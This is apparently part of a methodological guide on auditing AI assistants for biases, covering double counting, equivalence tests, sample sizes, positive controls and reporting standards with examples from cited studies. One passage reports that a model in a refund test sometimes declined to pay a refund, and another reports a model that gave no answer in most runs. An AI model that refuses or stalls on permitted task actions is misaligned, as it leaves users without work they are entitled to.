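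Real reports often fall somewhere between copies and fully independent evidence. Two inspectors from the same firm may share a faulty gauge and still make separate mistakes in reading it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this range with two sources that made three reports each. Each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. They varied how far reports from the same source shared their errors, and told the models. The table shows how far three agreeing reports from one source should move a belief that starts at 0.50.

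| Correlation between a source's errors | Worth in independent reports | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Models are often told to count each source once to prevent double counting. This is right when the reports are copies, but when they have separate errors it discards two thirds of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases with separate errors, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities as a result. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 of the 744, and its answers moved slightly closer. How well a model follows a rule about evidence is therefore a poor measure of whether the rule improved its beliefs.

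The same problem arises when several AI agents share a memory. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents with the same underlying model or document collection may provide much less independent information than their three messages appear to. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that a claim's admission to shared memory depended more on the form of its second source than on whether it was true.

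Comparing repeated with fresh counter-evidence, as in the test for stubbornness, also reveals double counting. Notes about four separate late orders, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, should lower a belief from 0.50 to 0.06, but four notes about the same late order should lower it only to 0.33. The auditor can then repeat the same-order test with notes the assistant wrote itself. If the assistant counts the order once when the notes identify it, but more than once when its own notes do not, the error entered when it left the source out of its notes.

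## What counts as a null result?

Suppose an auditor swaps the order of the supplier notes, sees little or no change in the assistant's verdicts, and reports "no bias found". That phrase can describe five different situations:

- The effect is small. The auditor ran enough trials to rule out any effect large enough to matter.
- There is too little data. The assistant may be strongly biased, but a handful of trials can't show it.
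- The test can't detect the effect. An assistant that answers "I can't say" in every run gives the same answer in both orders, however the notes influence it.
- Opposite effects cancel. The assistant follows the first notes for some suppliers and the last notes for others, so the average effect is zero.
- The design guarantees the result. A retriever that never sees dates can't prefer newer notes, so swapping the dates changes nothing.

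Only a result of the first kind is experimental evidence that a bias is small. A guarantee built into the design can be more reliable than any statistic, but the evidence for it comes from reading the software. If an auditor swaps the notes' dates a thousand times and gets a thousand identical lists, this shows only that the retriever ignores dates. Other software may still sort the retrieved notes by date before the model reads them.

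Researchers who study people often treat a failure to find an effect as proof that there isn't one. For *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) searched one journal for the phrase "no effect" and found it in 108 articles. Almost all of them concluded that there was no effect from a result that was merely not statistically significant.

### What a significance test leaves out

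Suppose the auditor tests the assistant on 200 invented suppliers, once with the favourable notes first and once with the unfavourable notes first. The verdict is the same in both orders for 194 suppliers. The assistant approves four of the others only when the favourable notes come first, and two only when they come last. Putting the favourable notes first therefore raises the approval rate by 1 percentage point.

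McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no answers, uses only the pairs in which the answer changed. If order had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of the 64 possible sequences of six tosses, 44 give a split at least as uneven as the observed four to two. The p-value is 44/64, or 0.69, so the auditor has not detected an effect.

But this calculation leaves out the 194 pairs that didn't change. Four changes one way and two the other give the same p-value in a test with 40 pairs, where the difference is 5 percentage points, and in one with 20,000 pairs, where it is 0.01 percentage points. With five changes or fewer, the p-value can't fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 even if all the changes go the same way, because five coin tosses all land the same way in 2 of 32 possible sequences, a p-value of 0.0625.

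An interval is more informative because it shows which effects the data allow. If $b$ verdicts change one way and $c$ the other way among $n$ pairs, the difference and its standard error are approximately

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n}\qquad\qquad SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the example, $d$ is 1 point and $SE$ is 1.22 points. The 90 per cent interval is $d\pm1.645\,SE$, or about −1 to 3 points.

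### The smallest effect that matters

No test can confirm that an effect is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but a test can show that an effect is too small to matter. Someone must first decide how small that is. When patients rate their back pain on a 100-millimetre line, researchers use a threshold of 9 millimetres, the difference at which patients say they feel slightly better. For the supplier assistant, the firm can base the threshold on how many of its decisions an effect would change. If the firm assesses 1,000 suppliers a year, an order effect of 5 percentage points adds or removes 50 approvals, and the firm may decide to tolerate any smaller effect.

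Where there is no such guide, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. That is a poor rule for an audit, because audits with fewer resources would then allow larger biases.

In 1987 the statistician Donald Schuirmann described what is now the standard method, the two one-sided tests, for comparing drugs. Given a margin $m$, one test tries to rule out effects of $-m$ or lower and the other tries to rule out effects of $m$ or higher:

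$$\frac{d+m}{SE}\ge1.645\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d-m}{SE}\le-1.645$$

With a 5-point margin, the test statistics for the 200 suppliers are 4.9 and −3.3, so both tests succeed and the auditor can call the two orders equivalent. Checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the margin gives the same result. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 per cent chance of error on its own side.

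Equivalence tests also remove an incentive to collect noisy data. Noise makes it easier to find "no difference" in an ordinary significance test, but it makes equivalence harder to show in Schuirmann's test because it widens the confidence interval. *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures* points out this advantage in a comparison of manual and automated tests on tablets.

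As Lakens explains, combining the two kinds of test gives four possible outcomes. Here they are for the supplier audit with a 5-point margin:

| Changes each way | Pairs | Effect (points) | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 200 | 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | Not detected | Yes |
| 400 and 200 | 20,000 | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 and 2 | 40 | 5 | −5.0 to 15.0 | Not detected | Not shown |
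| 40 and 10 | 200 | 15 | 9.5 to 20.5 | Yes | Not shown |

With 20,000 pairs, the auditor has detected a bias and shown that it is negligible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, tested for equivalence because it had more than 11,000 paired trials. With 40 pairs, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant has no order effect or a large one.

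The auditor must choose the margin before seeing the data. The interval for the 200 suppliers ends at 3.01 points, so the assistant passes with a margin of 5 and narrowly fails with a margin of 3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its margin at 5 points in advance and also reported results for 3 and 7, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the margin.

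Another option is to report the tightest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. For the 200 suppliers, this margin is about 3 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also calculates its margins from the data, but uses them only to rule out effects of that size or larger. If an effect just below the margin would still matter, the result is inconclusive.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that a bound on the effect of one run of a process doesn't limit how much small effects can build up over repeated runs. This is especially relevant to memory. If each rewriting of the supplier notes made approval 1 point more likely, twenty rewritings could add 20 points, even though each would pass a 5-point test.

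### No changes in twenty pairs

Now suppose the auditor tests only 20 suppliers and no verdict changes. The formula above gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0, which looks like perfect certainty. It is actually a failure of the approximation. If order changes the verdict for a share $r$ of all suppliers, the chance of seeing no change in 20 independent pairs is

$$(1-r)^{20}$$

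When the true rate of change $r$ is 0.14, the chance of seeing no changes is still about 5 per cent. So the true rate could be about 14 per cent, and the changes could all go the same way. The auditor would need 59 pairs with no changes to rule out a rate of 5 per cent.

Xiao and Yu used an interval that avoids this failure. When an agent never gave the wrong answer in either order across 200 worlds, their interval for the difference ran from −1.9 to 1.9 points.

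### How many pairs an audit needs

The number of pairs depends on how often the answer changes, whichever way it goes. If that share is $p_d$ and the true average effect is zero, the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence is about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,p_d}{m^2}\approx\frac{8.56\,p_d}{m^2}$$

If 3 per cent of verdicts change, a 5-point margin requires 103 pairs and a 2-point margin requires 643. If 20 per cent change, they require 686 and 4,282. An assistant that changes its verdicts often therefore needs a much larger audit, even if the changes are evenly split between the two directions. The required number of pairs also rises if the true effect is not zero, because the interval is then centred closer to one edge of the margin.

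Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies equivalence tests to models compressed to save memory. Singh's formula uses 0.842 where the formula that Lakens gives uses 1.282. The lower value is too low when the true effect is zero, because both of Schuirmann's tests must succeed and either can fail. Singh's sample sizes therefore give a 60 per cent chance of success, not the stated 80. For one comparison with a 2-point margin, Singh calculates that 2,730 questions are needed, whereas Lakens's formula gives about 3,780.

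### Changes that cancel

Similar average accuracy can hide many differences in individual answers. Singh compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.12 per cent of answers were right in one version and wrong in the other, and 8.54 per cent were the reverse. In a separate collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, 145 showed identical accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

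In a bias audit, an equivalence test can miss strong effects that cancel each other out. Suppose an assistant assesses 100 suppliers with short files and 100 with long ones. Its verdict follows the first notes in 15 of the short files and the last notes in 15 of the long ones, and order makes no difference to the rest. The average effect is zero and the 90 per cent interval runs from −4.5 to 4.5 points, so the assistant passes an equivalence test with a 5-point margin despite a 15-point effect in each group.

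The auditor should therefore report the number of changes in each direction as well as the difference between them. An assistant may change many verdicts because it is erratic rather than biased. To check, the auditor can run each supplier twice with the notes in the same order. If 15 per cent of verdicts still change, swapping the order had no additional effect. If only 2 per cent change, the order is affecting individual verdicts. The auditor can then look for the pattern by splitting the results into groups, such as short and long files, but should choose the groups beforehand, because a search through enough groups will find one with an apparent bias.

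### Repeated runs are not new cases

Running 20 suppliers ten times each gives 200 pairs of verdicts, but not the information of 200 suppliers, because runs on the same supplier tend to agree. If $N$ is the total number of pairs, $k$ the number of repeats and $\rho$ the correlation between repeats, the equivalent number of independent pairs is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If runs on the same supplier have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 pairs give about as much information as 36 independent pairs. At a temperature of zero the repeats may be identical, in which case the figure falls to 20. The clustered bootstrap is a simple safeguard. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole suppliers at random, with all their runs, and recalculating the effect each time.

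*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should hand work over to tools, claims equivalence within 5 points based on the averages of three runs. It also acknowledges that the runs are not independent samples, because they differ only through small variations on the provider's servers. The runs varied so little that another comparison produced a standardised effect above 30, when psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Three nearly identical runs show that a result is repeatable on the same questions, but not that it would hold for new ones.

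Valencia-Clavijo gives a similar warning about the anchoring experiment on small models. Its significance tests treat the 101 possible answers to a question, from 0% to 100%, as separate observations, although they all come from the same model reading the same prompts. So we can't infer from the p-values how the model would respond to a new question.

Results on new cases can vary a great deal. In the refund tasks of Mishra and Mishra, one agent with an embedding retriever succeeded 45, 90 and 75 per cent of the time with three random seeds. An auditor who ran only one seed could have reported that the agent's memory was poor or excellent, depending on the seed.

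### Correcting for many tests

An audit often tests many models for several biases. If no bias exists, twenty independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's correction reduces this risk by sorting the p-values and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

Xiao and Yu counted an effect as detected only if its 95 per cent interval excluded zero and McNemar's test remained significant after Holm's correction. The correction makes false alarms rarer but real effects harder to detect, so it produces more "not detected" results without making any of them stronger evidence for a null. Under this rule, it made no detectable difference who had done the earlier searches. For eight of the ten models, the data also showed equivalence within 5 points. But Qwen3-Next changed strategy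 8 points less often when the earlier searches were someone else's, with an interval from −15.6 to −0.3. The p-value was 0.056 even before correction, so the effect counted as "not detected", although the data are consistent with a large one.

An auditor who tests ten models for equivalence and claims that all ten are unbiased doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because one failure defeats the claim. A correction is necessary if the auditor tests twenty models and advertises only those that passed.

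### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another. It is a likelihood ratio, like the ones for the supplier notes, but it compares hypotheses about the assistant. For the six changed verdicts, the hypothesis of no order effect makes each direction equally likely, so the chance of exactly four changes one way and two the other is 15/64, or 0.234. Suppose the rival hypothesis treats every possible rate, from all changes going one way to all going the other, as equally likely. It then gives each of the seven possible counts a chance of 1/7. The Bayes factor is

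$$\frac{15/64}{1/7}\approx1.6$$

These data therefore favour "no order effect" by only 1.6 to 1. That doesn't contradict the equivalence test. The Bayes factor here compares hypotheses about the direction of the changes, and six changes provide little evidence about direction. The equivalence test concerns the size of the overall effect, which must be small if only six of 200 verdicts changed.

The Bayes factor also depends on the rival hypothesis. If the rival hypothesis is that 60 per cent of changes follow the first notes, the factor falls to 0.75, which slightly favours bias. Auditors should therefore choose the rival hypothesis in advance, as they would a margin, and report it with the factor.

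### Three models with no detected harm

These distinctions matter in Xiao and Yu's test, in which the user makes a wrong suggestion. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Positive figures in the table mean the suggestion did harm, and negative ones mean it helped.

| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Within 5 points both ways? | Rules out a 5-point harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
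| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −3.0 to 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | −4.8 to 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −5.7 to 1.6 | No | Yes |

Xiao and Yu set a 5-point margin before the main runs and applied it to the 90 per cent intervals, which gives the same verdicts. Sonnet 5's interval ran from −5.05 to 1.00, extending 0.05 points beyond the margin.

On the test that Xiao and Yu planned, Sonnet 5 is not equivalent within 5 points. It failed on the side where the wrong suggestion improved accuracy, and its interval still gives good evidence against a harm of that size. The suggestion could have this effect because the user who made it also asked the agent to check it. A firm that cares only about harm can use a single one-sided test, which all three models would pass. But it should decide this in advance, since dropping one side after seeing a failure there makes the test easier to pass.

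### Could the test have found a bias?

A narrow interval doesn't show that a system is unbiased if the test would have given the same result for a biased one. The auditor therefore needs a positive control, a condition in which an effect is known to exist. Valencia-Clavijo used the original anchoring question about African countries in the United Nations for this purpose and left it out of the rankings. This control is weak because a model could reproduce the famous result from memory and still respond differently to new questions.

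The effect of a positive control should also be about as large as the smallest effect that matters. A control that shifts estimates by 60 points doesn't show that the test could detect a shift of 5. To check the analysis, the auditor can alter 5 per cent of the verdicts in a copy of the records to follow the first notes, and see whether the calculations reveal the change. To check the rest of the test, the auditor can tell the assistant to give the first notes extra weight and run the test again.

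For a memory test, it helps to know the lowest and highest scores a system could get. In Mishra and Mishra's hardest tasks, agents without memory almost never succeeded, and giving agents complete transcripts showed the best each model could do. Claude Opus 4.8 fell short even with complete transcripts because it sometimes declined to pay a refund, so a low score with a memory store would not have shown that the store had failed. Claude Sonnet 5 got full marks with complete transcripts, so Mishra and Mishra could attribute its lower score with an embedding retriever to the retriever.

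Refusals can also hide an order effect. When Xiao and Yu supplied all the documents in full, GLM-5 never gave the wrong name in either order, which easily met the 5-point margin. But it gave no name in most runs. It gave the right name in 73 of 200 runs when a document supporting that name came first, and in 60 when a document supporting the wrong name came first. GPT-5.6 Luna's correct answers fell from 141 to 125. Either fall could be due to chance, but the main measure counted only wrong names, so it could not detect a change from the right answer to no answer.

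A retriever that can't detect negation produces another misleading null. Abrishamchian and colleagues found that two dense retrievers gave a document and its negated twin almost the same score. Suppose such a retriever returns the same two favourable and two unfavourable notes for both matched queries about the valve maker. If this happens in 200 different stores, the auditor can correctly report that the retriever doesn't favour the supplier. But a reader who sees "no confirmation bias" may assume that the assistant can find complaints when it looks for them, although this retriever can't search for just one side.

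The auditor can rule out ambiguous notes as the cause of the identical lists by giving the same notes and queries to a person or a strong reranker. If either one can separate the two sides and the retriever can't, the lists are identical because the retriever is insensitive to the request.

### A null that disappeared when the questions changed places

A test can have enough data and still give a null result that depends on one detail of its design. In DERELAB, the puzzles with invented words, Gemma-4-26B-A4B (the paper calls it Gemma-4-MoE) seemed free of confirmation bias. The gap between its accuracy after agreeing updates and after defeating ones was only −0.007. The interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.5 to 1.6, around the unbiased value of 1, so too little data did not seem to be the problem.

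In the standard version, the model first answered the question about the claim and then said whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened it. Sadhu and colleagues reversed these two questions for six models:

| Model | Gap, standard order | Gap, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −0.007 | 0.259 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.082 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.088 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.224 | 0.305 |
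| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.597 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.670 | 0.816 |

With the questions in a different order, Gemma-4-26B-A4B had a clear bias on the same puzzles and new facts. It is safer to conclude that the model showed no bias in one format and a substantial bias in another than to call its original result an artefact of question order, as Sadhu and colleagues do. Neither order is the natural one, and having to label the new fact first may itself have made the model worse at revising its answer.

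More data of the same kind would not have revealed this. Sadhu and colleagues also generated 20 new sets of easy puzzles, and the model's accuracy on the same type of puzzle varied by only about 3 per cent of its average. Repeating a test with new cases checks whether the result depended on which cases were chosen, but the format stays the same each time.

The reversal also weakens the finding that models recognised unfavourable facts without changing their answers. When Gemma-4-31B had to label the new fact first, the share of defeating facts it correctly labelled as weakening fell from 97 to 26 per cent. For Qwen3-32B, the share fell from 80 to 41 per cent. Much of this apparent understanding depended on answering the other question first. The six models did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, which had shown the largest mismatch between labels and answers.

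An auditor can't try every format, but can change a few details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the questions or the wording of the instructions. If the result is still null in every format tested, the auditor can report a null result for that range of formats. Otherwise, the report should give the result for each format separately, since an average would hide which format revealed the bias.

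### What a credible report must state

Published claims of equivalence often leave out the information needed to check them. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original. None had a numerical equivalence margin set in advance, and none came with the individual answers for the tasks behind it.

A credible report of a null result needs to state seven things. Xiao and Yu's paper states all seven for its Sonnet 4.6 result, which can serve as an example.

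| What to state | Sonnet 4.6 after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| Standard of correct behaviour | An unsure user's wrong suggestion should not change how often the agent finds the right answer |
| Margin | 5 points either way, fixed before the main runs but not publicly registered |
| Positive control | Six other models lost between 15.2 and 43.5 points in the same test |
| Sample and interval | 200 fictional worlds, each with and without the suggestion; −3.0 to 0.9 points |
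| Step tested | The final answer, with separate records of which counter-evidence the agent found and opened |
| Configuration | Keyword search with up to three results, eight tool uses, very short documents |
| Missing data | None in these 200 pairs |

The positive control shows that the test can detect harm in some models, but all six effects were at least three times the margin. A planted effect of 5 points would be a better check.

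The configuration should include the scoring method as well as the model, retriever and prompts. In a small test on one model, Singh changed only the software that extracted final answers from the model's text. Measured accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent on the same output. A scoring fault of that size could easily hide a 5-point bias or create a false one.

When answers are missing, the auditor can calculate the effect twice, first filling the gaps with the answers that make it largest and then with those that make it smallest. In the test with wrong suggestions, Haiku 4.5 had three missing answers, and its accuracy fell by 14.5 to 16 points, depending on how they were filled. Claude Fable 5 had 94 missing answers, and its range was too wide to be conclusive. These ranges don't include sampling error, which adds further uncertainty.

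With all seven items, the auditor can state the null precisely: when an unsure user suggested a wrong answer and asked for a check, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy with this search tool changed by less than 5 points. These 200 pairs don't support the much broader claim that Sonnet 4.6 has no confirmation bias.
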